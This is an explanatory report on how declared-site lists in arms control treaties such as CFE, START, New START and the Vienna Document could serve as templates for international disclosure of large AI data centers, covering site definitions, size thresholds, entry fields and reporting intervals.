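# Declared-site lists in arms control treaties as templates for AI data centers

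## What are these treaties, and why list AI data centers?

A declared-site list is a list that one state gives another under an arms control agreement, identifying the places that hold items the agreement covers, such as tanks, missiles or bombers. The receiving state can check the list with satellites or inspectors. The United States, Russia and most of Europe have used such lists since the end of the Cold War, but no treaty requires one state to tell another the locations of the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence.

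To change that, two rival states would have to agree on how large a data center must be to be listed, where one site ends and the next begins, what to report about each site, and how soon to report a change. They would also need rules on who may visit and what happens when one state suspects a site the other has not listed. Diplomats have already answered most of these questions for armies and nuclear missiles. Four of the agreements below contain lists of sites or forces, and the fifth opens whole countries to observation from the air.

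### The five agreements

Members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in November 1990. It is legally binding and caps heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could hold 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the Ukrainian defense outlet Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments in CFE Flank Zone*. It could keep only 16,500 of those tanks in active units; the rest had to go into designated storage sites, and each state had to tell the others where those sites were and what they held, as the US nonprofit NTI explains.

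The CFE Treaty still exists in law, but much of its substance is gone. Russia withdrew in November 2023. The same day, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023) announced that the United States would suspend its obligations toward every other party from 7 December, and NATO declared that its other members in the treaty intended to do the same. Kazakhstan gave notice of its own suspension in December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, the official record because the Netherlands is the treaty's depositary. A state that suspends its obligations stops carrying them out, but this does not end the treaty, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), still counted it among the agreements in force on 1 January 2026.

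The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which covered long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and bound the United States, Russia and three other Soviet successor states. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* records that START expired on 5 December 2009 after 15 years in operation. The United States and Russia still wanted transparency, but with less cost and complexity, so they kept parts of START's system of lists and inspections in simpler form. Former START inspectors on both negotiating teams helped adapt the system for the next treaty.

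That next treaty was New START, also legally binding, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010 and brought into force in February 2011. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*, it limited each state to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and no agreement has replaced it, so the United States and Russia have no treaty duty to send each other a list of their strategic missile bases. That week, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported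 that Moscow had offered to extend the limits and that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions. On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) also found no specific reductions or timetable for negotiations in the declaration.

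The Vienna Document works differently from the other three. It covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which stretches from North America to Central Asia. The first version dates from 1990 and the current one from 2011. It sets no ceilings, but each state tells the others once a year how its forces in Europe are organized, where they are and what major equipment they have. Each state also gives advance notice of large exercises. The document is politically binding, so governments have promised to follow it but have not ratified it as a treaty. SIPRI lists it as in force at the start of 2026.

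The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992 and in force since 2002, is included here for its overflights, although it contains no list of military sites. Each party must accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights, which may cover its entire territory, so a state can photograph places that nobody has declared. The preamble, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), lists monitoring "existing or future arms control agreements" among the treaty's possible uses. The treaty remains legally binding for 32 states, though the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, told a review conference in October 2025 that it meant to stay, according to *MFA* (2025) from the state news agency BelTA.

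### What a list is for

The CFE Treaty, START and New START limited forces, while the Vienna Document only requires states to disclose them. The difference matters for data centers because a limit is much harder to negotiate than disclosure. To cap AI computing, two states would have to agree on a unit of measurement, a ceiling, and what each gets under it, whereas disclosure only requires them to agree on which sites are large enough to report.

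One argument for disclosure, even without a limit, comes from a 2026 essay by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon. *Trust, but P(verify)* argues that governments facing a consequential technology under uncertainty cannot ignore worst cases, and that good verification helps them avoid planning around those cases. A government that knows roughly how many AI chips its rival has, and where, has less reason to suspect a secret lead. But a rival could also use the list to choose what to spy on or bomb. Disclosure may also show a government that it really is behind, which may not reassure it, so disclosure helps most when governments fear something worse than the truth.

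A list is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs on it is missing. Suppose a state lists ten data centers holding two million AI chips in total, and inspectors visit all ten and count two million chips. The list is correct, but if the state also has an eleventh site with another million chips, the list is incomplete and omits a third of the state's chips.

Visits to listed sites can therefore show whether the list is correct, but they reveal almost nothing about whether it is complete. Checking completeness requires searching the rest of the country. The list makes that search easier if the agreement also requires all covered items to stay at listed places. The Congressional Research Service cites this requirement as an example of a "collateral constraint", a rule that mainly serves to make other rules checkable. Under this requirement, an observer who photographs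 a covered missile at an unlisted base has found a violation, even without knowing how many missiles the state owns. An equivalent rule for AI would make an unlisted hall full of AI chips a violation, whatever the chips were computing.

States do much of the searching with their own satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, which work from outside the other state's territory. Arms control texts call these systems national technical means. The United States and Russia would run them even without a treaty, since they supply ordinary military intelligence. A treaty can make them more useful, for instance by banning each side from interfering with the other's systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two states relied on national technical means for most of the information they needed to verify compliance, and from the 1980s their treaties added data exchanges,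 notifications and on-site inspections.

None of this produces certainty. American governments have called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. By that standard, a few hidden tanks did not matter much, because they could not change the outcome of a war. The decision was also political, since analysts could describe satellite images, but leaders had to decide whether ambiguous evidence amounted to a violation and whether to act on it. States writing a data center agreement would have to decide how much hidden computing would matter and how quickly, and they have no agreed figure to start from.

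Proposals for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model instead. Panda warns that writers on AI tend to conflate two kinds of nuclear verification with different aims. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear program is civilian and that nobody has diverted material toward weapons. In arms control verification, states check each other's compliance with an agreement. Two rivals exchanging lists of data centers would be doing arms control verification, so military treaties are the closer precedent, even though most data centers are civilian.

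### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a large building, or a group of them, full of computers built around AI chips. These processors, mostly GPUs, carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Technicians mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in cabinets called racks, and connect the racks with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one task. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Answering users' questions with the finished model takes the same general kind of hardware, so a count of chips, unlike the CFE Treaty's count of tanks, does not show what the hardware is for.

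The industry usually measures a site's size by its electrical power, in megawatts (millions of watts), because power limits how many chips can run at once. A large site needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, and usually batteries or generators in case the grid fails. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat. Liquid or air carries the heat away from the chips, and chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans release it outdoors.

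The largest campuses are now big enough to measure in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). In 2025, companies announced plans to complete two such campuses in 2026. The one in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was to draw about 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio about 1 gigawatt. Meta designed another campus, Hyperion in Louisiana, to grow to as much as 5 gigawatts over several years. One gigawatt is a fair working figure for the largest campuses in late 2026. It is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the average consumption of about 800,000 American homes.

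A one-gigawatt campus could power roughly 460,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that went into wide use in 2025. If the campus uses a fifth of its power for cooling and other overheads, 800 megawatts remain for the racks. A rack of 72 chips draws about 125 kilowatts, so 800 megawatts is enough for 6,400 racks. Newer chips draw different amounts, so the figure gives only the order of magnitude.

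A gigawatt campus suits a declared-site list because it takes years to build and, unlike a missile on a truck, cannot be moved. But a state could move the racks inside, spreading 6,400 of them over many smaller buildings. A list of buildings therefore records where the power supply is, but only indirectly where the chips are.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, backed the idea of deliberately slowing AI development, calling for developers to "pace" the most advanced systems. Panda asks how anyone would know, in a slowdown involving more than one country, whether the others were complying. Most ways of checking would require knowing early on where the large data centers are.

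Governments have not gone as far. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported, but that is far short of exchanging site lists. In 2025 the members of the United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance began alongside it. SIPRI describes a poor climate for anything stricter, with many states now putting military and political advantage ahead of arms control and increasingly unwilling to accept transparency measures they think might help an adversary.

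That reluctance matters for a data center list, which is primarily a transparency measure. Panda expects the main obstacles to AI verification to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons, but argues for doing the technical work now, even if an opening for diplomacy looks unlikely. Much of that work consists of definitions and procedures, which Panda calls annoying and critical. A data center list first needs a definition of what counts as one site.

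## What counts as one site?

Army regiments can share a base or spread their battalions over several. The CFE Treaty's negotiators therefore counted military units and pieces of land separately. Data centers raise the same difficulty because several companies may rent halls on one campus, and one company may run a single task across many.

### Units and land in the CFE Treaty

CFE inspectors check one object of verification at a time. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), this is usually a brigade, regiment or air wing that holds equipment the treaty limits. A battalion, the next level down, counts as its own object if it is independent or at a separate location. Depots, independent repair units, training establishments and military airfields also count, as do the sites where states scrapped or converted surplus weapons.

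A declared site is a place containing one or more of these objects. It includes all the land inside its outer boundary, which may be a fence or a natural feature, plus any associated firing ranges, workshops and rail loading points where covered equipment is routinely present. A garrison with a tank regiment, an artillery regiment and an independent repair unit is therefore one declared site with three objects. Each state's inspection quota is a percentage of its number of objects, so a government cannot reduce the inspections it must accept by moving three regiments to one site.

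Some places count only if enough equipment is used there. A military airfield with no other object on it counts if at least six combat aircraft or combat helicopters routinely fly from it. A training establishment counts if a unit there uses at least 30 items limited by the treaty, or more than 12 in any single category. Without the single-category test, a tank school with 29 tanks would not count. Storage sites have no minimum, so even a depot with one tank counts.

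The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990) also lets a state treat the battalions of one regiment as a single location if they are within 15 kilometers of each other or of their headquarters. If a regiment has its headquarters in a town and three battalions 10 kilometers outside it, the state may report one object or report the battalions separately. Fewer objects mean fewer inspections, so the state has a reason to merge them.

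Under the negotiators' rules, splitting a force into units too small to count does not take it off the list. If units below battalion size hold treaty-limited equipment and report directly to a division that has no brigades or regiments, the division itself becomes the object.

One deliberate gap is that equipment outside the regular armed forces, such as an interior ministry's tanks, does not make its unit an object of verification. The state must still report where the tanks are. A similar exemption based on ownership would leave few sites on a data center list, because companies own most data centers.

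### Facilities in New START, units in the Vienna Document

New START sorted sites by function. It recognized bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and separate facilities for producing, storing, repairing, loading and dismantling weapons, along with test ranges, training facilities and space launch sites. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, goes through each definition, and few contain a numerical threshold. A training facility, for instance, was one that a state had specified as such, so the two governments could choose which ones to designate. This did little harm because the treaty also required missiles to stay at listed kinds of places.

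The two governments drew the boundary of each inspectable site on a diagram, which set the limits of an inspection. They also exchanged two lists of facilities. One gave the places open to inspection and the airport where inspectors would arrive for each. The other gave the names, locations and coordinates of places closed to inspection, which needed no diagram. A state could thus admit that a facility existed without letting anyone in. The analysis does not describe inspections at production facilities. A data center agreement could list military and intelligence computing sites as closed to inspection, since governments would otherwise be tempted to leave them out.

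A missile submarine may spend years in a shipyard for overhaul, and listing it there would have given the other side grounds to inspect the yard. The United States and Russia listed it at its home base instead, as they had under START. According to the analysis, they could not adequately protect sensitive equipment and technology during a shipyard inspection, and national technical means could generally keep track of submarines anyway. A government might ask for the same treatment for a laboratory that tests unreleased AI chips. Secrecy would be just as good a reason for the exemption, but satellites cannot follow chips inside a building, so the other side would give up its main check by agreeing.

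The Vienna Document has no equivalent of the declared site. Under *Vienna Document 1994* (1994), an earlier version issued by the OSCE's predecessor, the CSCE, each state reported its land forces down to brigades and regiments. Each entry gave the unit's place in the chain of command, authorized strength, major weapons and the normal peacetime location of its headquarters. An air unit's entry also named its airfield, but no entry gave the boundaries of the unit's land.

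Applied to AI, this method would produce a list of operators. A company would report its chips in a single entry and give the address of its head office, possibly hundreds of kilometers from the nearest chip. The list would help a government learn who controls the computing, but it would be little use to an analyst choosing which sites to watch by satellite.

### Setting a threshold for data centers

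Universities, hospitals and ordinary firms own small numbers of AI chips, so an agreement that listed all of these institutions would be unmanageable. Negotiators could set a minimum size for listing, measured by electrical power, number of chips or computing capacity.

Power is the easiest threshold to check from outside, because substations and cooling equipment are visible and grid companies keep records. The European Union already uses it in its energy reporting rules for data centers, which start at 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, or four racks of Blackwell chips. But a power threshold also covers data centers that only store files or mine cryptocurrency, and it misses chips in storage, which draw no power.

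A fixed power threshold also allows more computing as chips improve. Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of the generation before Blackwell, needs about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. A 100-megawatt site that loses a fifth of its power to overheads, as the gigawatt campus does, could run about 60,000 of them. It could run only about 46,000 Blackwell chips, but each performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second, so the site's capacity would nearly double on the same power supply.

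In that example, a count of chips would have fallen by a quarter even though capacity rose. A treaty that counts chips would also have to define one chip, since a Blackwell consists of two large pieces of silicon in a single package and could be counted as one chip or two. However, inspectors can check a chip count with little more than a list of serial numbers.

Computing capacity is closest to what governments want to know, because it largely determines how fast a site can train a model, but it is also the hardest to observe. The parties would have to agree on how many chips of one type equal one of another, which depends on the numerical precision of the calculation. Two sites of equal capacity may also differ in memory and network speed, which affect the models they can train.

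### MIRI's sixteen-chip rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superhuman AI for now, has drafted a full treaty with a capacity threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s, and requires each state to keep all such clusters in facilities it has declared. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them work on a task together.

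The draft thus has two layers, as the CFE Treaty does. The cluster is the unit counted, and the declared facility is the place that holds it. The threshold is very low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips is more than ten times over the limit.

The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s mainly because of its restrictions on training. States would have to report and get approval for any training run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. At eight-bit precision and half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore train a small model, but an illegal run would be impractically slow. Scher and colleagues add that very few individuals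 own 16 H100s, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident. They did not set the threshold lower partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, and they expect even 16 to be difficult to enforce.

These reasons suit a ban on large training runs, where any hidden cluster is a potential violation. A list meant only to show a rival where the large data centers are can have a much higher size threshold. That threshold should arguably be near the smallest size the rival could find for itself, because below it neither side could tell whether the other's list was complete. The table converts several thresholds into Blackwell chips and site power, using the same assumptions as for the gigawatt campus, and includes MIRI's view of how hard such sites are to find.

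| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Blackwell chips | Power of the site | Difficulty of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 87 megawatts | easy |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 9 megawatts | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.9 megawatts | unclear |
| 100 | 40 | 90 kilowatts | may be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 6 or 7 | 14 kilowatts | likely to be challenging |

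On these figures, about 10,000 H100-equivalents is a defensible starting point for disclosure. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged version of their agreement that would start with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents and later lower the threshold to 10,000. A state could also borrow the CFE Treaty's double test and list any data center above either 10,000 H100-equivalents or, say, 50 megawatts. Under the power test, the state would have to account for large buildings it described as ordinary data centers. The capacity test would cover warehouses and smaller sites with efficient chips.

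Neither number would stay right for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep covering the same abilities, a threshold of 10,000 would have to drop to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two, close to the size at which they are unsure anyone could find the site. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the cluster threshold immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. The CFE Treaty never needed such a procedure for its airfields because the threat from six combat aircraft did not grow that quickly.

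### Two campuses 12 kilometers apart

Suppose a company runs a one-gigawatt campus of five equal buildings, with about 460,000 Blackwell chips. It then builds a sixth of the same size on separate land 12 kilometers away and connects it to the campus by fiber. To apply the military rules, we can treat the company's local operation as a regiment and each property as a battalion.

| Rule | How it counts the two properties |
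|---|---|
| CFE declared site | Two sites, because each has its own boundary |
| CFE object of verification | One object if the state uses the 15-kilometer rule, otherwise two |
| New START facility | Two facilities, each with its own diagram |
| Vienna Document unit | One unit, at the address of its headquarters |
| MIRI's draft | One chip cluster in two declared facilities |

The CFE result would change if the company built 4 kilometers farther out, because the state could no longer merge the properties. The distance has some military meaning, since a battalion 15 kilometers away can rejoin its regiment quickly. Distance affects computers much less. A signal takes about 60 microseconds to travel 12 kilometers through fiber and about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, a delay engineers can often work around.

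The New START category for missile bases offers another solution. One base could include silos scattered over thousands of square kilometers, with the database giving coordinates for each silo. Two campuses could share one entry with two sets of coordinates. This would disclose each location, but also let a company with sites in ten provinces declare them all as one site.

MIRI's definition is too broad for negotiators to use for counting sites. One pair of optical fibers can carry roughly a thousand times the 25 gigabits per second specified in the draft, and large cloud companies join all their data centers with such cables. Read literally, the definition would make each company's worldwide network one cluster. This causes no problem in the draft, where the definition only decides whether chips must be in a declared facility. But it would be a poor basis for an inspection quota, because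 a company with fifty campuses would count only once.

The property boundary is therefore the better definition of a declared site, with the fiber link noted in the entry. Choosing what to count as an object inside that boundary is harder. Buildings are easy to see, but they vary far more in size than regiments do, and a company could reduce its count by building one enormous hall instead of five smaller ones. Negotiators could instead count one object for every 100,000 H100-equivalents. The original campus would then contain 11 or 12 objects, however many buildings it had.

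### When one training run uses many sites

Companies already train models across several data centers. Google did so for the largest version of its first Gemini model, announced in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft connected campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models together. In a common arrangement, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then combine their changes. Combining them less often usually makes training less efficient but allows slower connections between sites.

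A state can get around any threshold for a single site by splitting its computing capacity among smaller sites. For example, twenty data centers of 5 megawatts each, scattered across a country, have the same capacity as a 100-megawatt campus. Each has about 2,300 Blackwell chips, or 5,750 H100-equivalents, so under a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, none of them would be on the list.

MIRI's draft closes this gap on paper by counting chips as one cluster if they are networked so that they can work on a task together, however far apart they are. Its memory limit is also meant to hinder people who try the same trick with groups of chips below the 16-chip threshold. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. By a common rule of thumb, training needs at least 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), so a group at the limit could hold a model of up to 80 billion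 parameters, far smaller than the largest models of 2026.

An outside observer may see twenty buildings but cannot tell whether they are training one model or serving twenty sets of customers, and the operator can switch between the two in software. The CFE rule for small units avoids this problem by following the chain of command, which is easier to document. An equivalent rule for AI would add up the computing capacity of all the sites under one operator. If the total passed the threshold, the state would have to list every site above a lower threshold, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of what the site was being used for at the time. A state that wanted to cheat could still divide the sites among shell companies.

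Listing the training run would be worse, because a run ends after weeks or months and has no boundary to draw on a map. It makes more sense for each campus to list its own chips once and name the campuses it works with. Both older treaties have entries of this kind. A CFE entry separately identifies equipment that belongs to an object at another declared site. New START listed each bomber under both its home base and its location at the time, but counted it toward the limits only at its home base, so no bomber counted twice.

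### Unfinished sites, warehouses and factories

A rival would want to know about a data center campus before it opens. New START specified exactly when each kind of new weapon came under the treaty. A missile was covered when it left the factory, a silo when builders had installed and closed its door, a submarine when it was launched, and a bomber when it first left the assembly building. These were single events, most of them outdoors, so the other side had some chance of seeing them.

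For a data center, the closest equivalent is probably when the grid company switches on the main power supply. The arrival of the chips matters more, but it is harder to see because they come in closed trucks. Under MIRI's definition, an empty building would not count until chips arrived, which could be very late for a rival that wanted warning. States could give earlier notice by following the Vienna Document, under which they also reported the major weapons they planned to deploy in the following year. A state could report a campus as planned when construction began and as operating when the power came on. Since companies open large campuses in stages, the state would have to report each building separately within one declared site.

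Chips in storage need their own category, because a warehouse has no large power supply or cooling system to reveal it. It could also be small, since the 6,400 racks of a gigawatt campus would cover about 4,500 square meters if placed side by side, which is less than a soccer field. The CFE Treaty counts stored weapons whether or not they work. Similarly, MIRI's draft counts broken or surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

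The CFE Treaty has a looser rule for weapons awaiting export. A state must identify a site only if the site normally holds more than 15 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces in total, more than five combat aircraft, or more than ten attack helicopters. A chip distributor with a few servers in stock could have a similar exemption if the agreement limited how long the chips could stay there.

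Data centers emptied of chips should probably stay on the list for a while. They still have power and cooling, so a company could install new racks much faster than it could build a replacement. CFE states must keep reporting a declared site for three years after removing all its covered equipment, if their armed forces still use it.

Chip factories do no AI training, but listing them could help reveal missing chips. If a rival knows how many chips have left the factories, it can compare that number with the total on the site list. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin when a factory makes the chips and to continue until technicians install them in a declared facility. They consider this feasible because few companies can make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate production of the special memory that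 AI chips use. New START had a modest version of this idea, in which each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory.

The missile factories were in the two countries that signed the treaty, but the most important chip factories are in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without a similar arrangement for chips, the United States and China could list the factories on their own territory and still miss most of the world's supply.

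## What does each entry say, and how often is it updated?

After two states agree which sites to list, they must decide what each entry should include and how quickly to update it. An entry with only a name and town would give inspectors little to check, while a full inventory could expose company and government secrets.

### A CFE entry, field by field

Every December, each CFE state gives the other parties a set of printed tables. The treaty's *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* prescribes the columns. In the table of declared sites, an entry for an invented garrison might read like this:

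| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Declared site record number | 41 |
| Name and location | Lipova, 49°20′30″ N, 21°10′40″ E |
| Point of entry | No. 3 |
| Objects of verification | No. 112, 7th Tank Regiment; No. 113, 9th Artillery Regiment |
| Battle tanks | 94 T-72s: 90 with the tank regiment, 4 decommissioned |
| Armored combat vehicles | 40 BMP-2s with the tank regiment |
| Artillery | 54 2S1 howitzers with the artillery regiment |
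| Eight other categories | None |

A site keeps the same record number in every later exchange, so an analyst can follow it for years even if the army renames it. The coordinates are accurate to the nearest 10 seconds of arc, or about 300 meters from north to south, which is enough to find the right barracks on a satellite image. A separate table gives the coordinates of the point of entry, where inspectors arrive in the country, and shows whether inspectors may come by air, sea or land.

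The state numbers its objects of verification in sequence through the whole table, so the last number is the national total, from which any reader can work out the inspection quota. The equipment columns include some items that the treaty does not limit, such as vehicles that look like armored personnel carriers, because an observer could mistake them for items it does limit. Where equipment belongs to no object, a one-word note gives the reason: "security", "decommissioned", "export", "reduced" or "research".

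The state also supplies an organization chart, each unit's holdings and the national totals, and each unit has the same record number throughout. The 7th Regiment's 90 tanks therefore have to appear in the entries for the garrison and the regiment, and in the national total. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, the state reports how many items entered and left service during the year, so other governments can check one year's total against the next.

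The same arithmetic would work for AI chips. If a state listed 2 million chips last year, then reported 900,000 additions and 100,000 removals, its new list should show 2.8 million. If it shows 2.6 million, 200,000 chips are unaccounted for. These checks catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but not a site the state omits from every table.

### Site diagrams and unique identifiers

The two nuclear treaties added a map. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required each side to draw its inspectable facilities to scale, showing the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and a reference point with coordinates. The diagram had to include every structure meant for declared items and large enough to hold them, unless its doorway was too small for the items to fit through. For underground structures, each side marked the entrance and drew the outline.

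New START kept the diagrams. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a state had 72 hours after announcing a new facility to send its diagram. If it put up another building inside the boundary, it could give inspectors an updated diagram when they came. To cut land out of the inspection site, it needed the other side's agreement in the treaty's joint commission, unless it had demolished a building there. A state therefore could not redraw the boundary on its own to exclude a building it wanted to hide.

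START's size test worked because missiles are long and need big doors. A rack of AI chips is about the size of a wardrobe and fits in almost any building. A data center diagram would need a different test, such as whether a building has enough power and cooling to run a set number of chips. That test would leave out storage buildings, so the diagram would have to show those separately.

New START also required a unique identifier, a number never used twice, on every missile and bomber. The owner chose the number and how to apply it, and the United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers. A state could not change an identifier after reporting it. When a missile was inside a canister or a silo, the owner copied the number somewhere inspectors could read it.

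AI chips already carry serial numbers, but in a liquid-cooled server they sit under metal plates. The operator could copy the numbers onto the front of each server, as missile crews did with canisters. Identifiers would help inspectors catch a state that trucks the same racks from site to site ahead of them, which a simple count would miss. New START limited a missile's transit between facilities to 30 days, and a similar limit would stop a state from claiming indefinitely that missing chips are in transit.

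Manufacturers' serial numbers can reveal how much a factory produces, as well as identify each item. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. A rival with a long list of chip numbers could try to estimate a chip factory's output the same way. States could avoid this by assigning random numbers for the treaty, but this would require relabeling hundreds of thousands of chips.

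### A sample entry for a data center

The table below shows the military fields adapted to the one-gigawatt campus with 460,000 Blackwell chips, as it stands before the company adds its sixth building 12 kilometers away.

| Field | Sample entry | How a rival could check it | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 17 | Compare with earlier lists | No |
| Name, coordinates and diagram | Riverside campus, five halls | Satellite images | Not for a site this large |
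| Point of entry | Nearest international airport | Public maps | No |
| Owner and operator | A property fund; an AI company | Company registers, in part | Usually not |
| Tenants | None | Documents shown on site | Often |
| Status of each hall | All five operating | Satellite images | Not once a hall opens |
| Power supply | 1,000 megawatts | Substation size; meters on site | The total is often public, hourly use is not |
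| AI chips by type | 460,000 Blackwell | Counts by inspectors | Yes |
| Chips in storage | 4,000 Blackwell | Counts by inspectors | Yes |
| Objects of verification | 12 | Calculation from the chip count | Yes, because it gives the rough chip count |
| Links to other sites | None yet; fiber to site 18 planned | Construction work, in part | Often |

The fields most useful to a rival are therefore the ones a company most wants to protect, and the hardest to check from outside. The open fields help somewhat with checking them. The declared number of chips is consistent with a one-gigawatt supply. If the entry listed 200,000 chips, the racks would need only about 350 megawatts, and the rival could ask why the site was drawing so much more. The operator would have to explain the difference, though the reason might be innocent, such as older or less efficient hardware.

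The entry has no field for what the chips are doing, which can change from day to day. It also leaves out their speed and memory, which states could report once for each type of chip. The Vienna Document works this way for weapons. Under the CSCE's 1994 version, each state supplied technical data and photographs of every type of major weapon, and updated them when it planned to deploy a new type. If another state had already described the same type, a state could just confirm that the data were valid for its own weapons. Confirming existing data would save effort where both rivals use Nvidia chips. Reporting speed and memory would be more sensitive for chips that a company designs only for its own use.

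### Who may see the list

START gave the public less information than it gave the other government. Each side could publish its own coordinates and site diagrams, but could not publish the other's without agreement. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) sorted START's notifications by secrecy. Governments could release most of them, including the six-monthly data, after three months, but always without coordinates or inspectors' names. For some, such as notices about the movement of mobile missiles, the sender could extend the ban on release for as long as it liked. Others, including the identifiers of mobile missiles, stayed closed to the public.

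New START was stricter. Each side could publish the other's national totals for deployed missiles and bombers, warheads, and launchers, but needed agreement to publish anything more detailed. An American could therefore learn how many warheads Russia had deployed without learning how many were at a particular base.

A data center agreement could follow New START by publishing national totals and sharing the entries for individual sites only between governments. Companies might still object, because the government receiving their chip counts could pass them to its own technology firms. START let governments share restricted data only with people who needed it for official work on the treaty. That rule was easier to trust when the data concerned missile bases, which had no commercial competitors. A company that lost a contract to a foreign rival would struggle to prove that the rival had seen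 its entry.

### How quickly the lists went out of date

The agreements combine a full list at fixed intervals with separate notices in between.

| Agreement | Full list | Notice after a change | Notice before a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Yearly on 15 December, valid for 1 January | Within 5 days of a 10 percent change in a unit's holdings in one category | 42 days before a permanent change in organization |
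| START | Every six months | Separate notices, including one for the start of work on a silo | Up to six months, before a new type of non-nuclear cruise missile reached its first bomber base |
| New START | Every six months, within 30 days of the end of the period | Within 5 days of most changes | 48 hours before a solid-fueled missile left its factory |
| Vienna Document | Yearly on 15 December, valid for 1 January | No general rule | 42 days before a large temporary increase in a unit's troops |

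The 2011 Vienna Document kept the yearly timetable and, according to the OSCE, also standardized the accuracy of the coordinates. Its 42-day rule applies when a state plans to add more than 1,500 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days. New START exempted warhead numbers from its five-day rule, and each side updated them only every six months. New START also kept eliminated facilities on record, as the CFE Treaty did with its three-year rule for emptied sites. It listed them as former sites, which inspectors could still visit.

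These intervals suited armies because regiments seldom triple in size within a year. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and its power draw grows by 10 percent a month. It would draw 177 megawatts after six months and 314 megawatts after a year. The next table shows how out of date a rival's information could become under each rule if that rule were the only one.

| Rule | Size on file | Actual size just before the next report |
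|---|---|---|
| Yearly list | 100 megawatts | about 300 megawatts |
| Six-monthly list, arriving 30 days after the period ends | 100 megawatts | 195 megawatts |
| Notice within 5 days of each 10 percent change | 100 megawatts | 112 megawatts |

Most updates to a data center list would come from the notices, but the CFE wording would need to be fixed. The protocol measures the 10 percent change from the last annual exchange, so it is unclear when a unit that has already reported one increase must report the next. For a data center, the state should measure each change from the last figure it reported.

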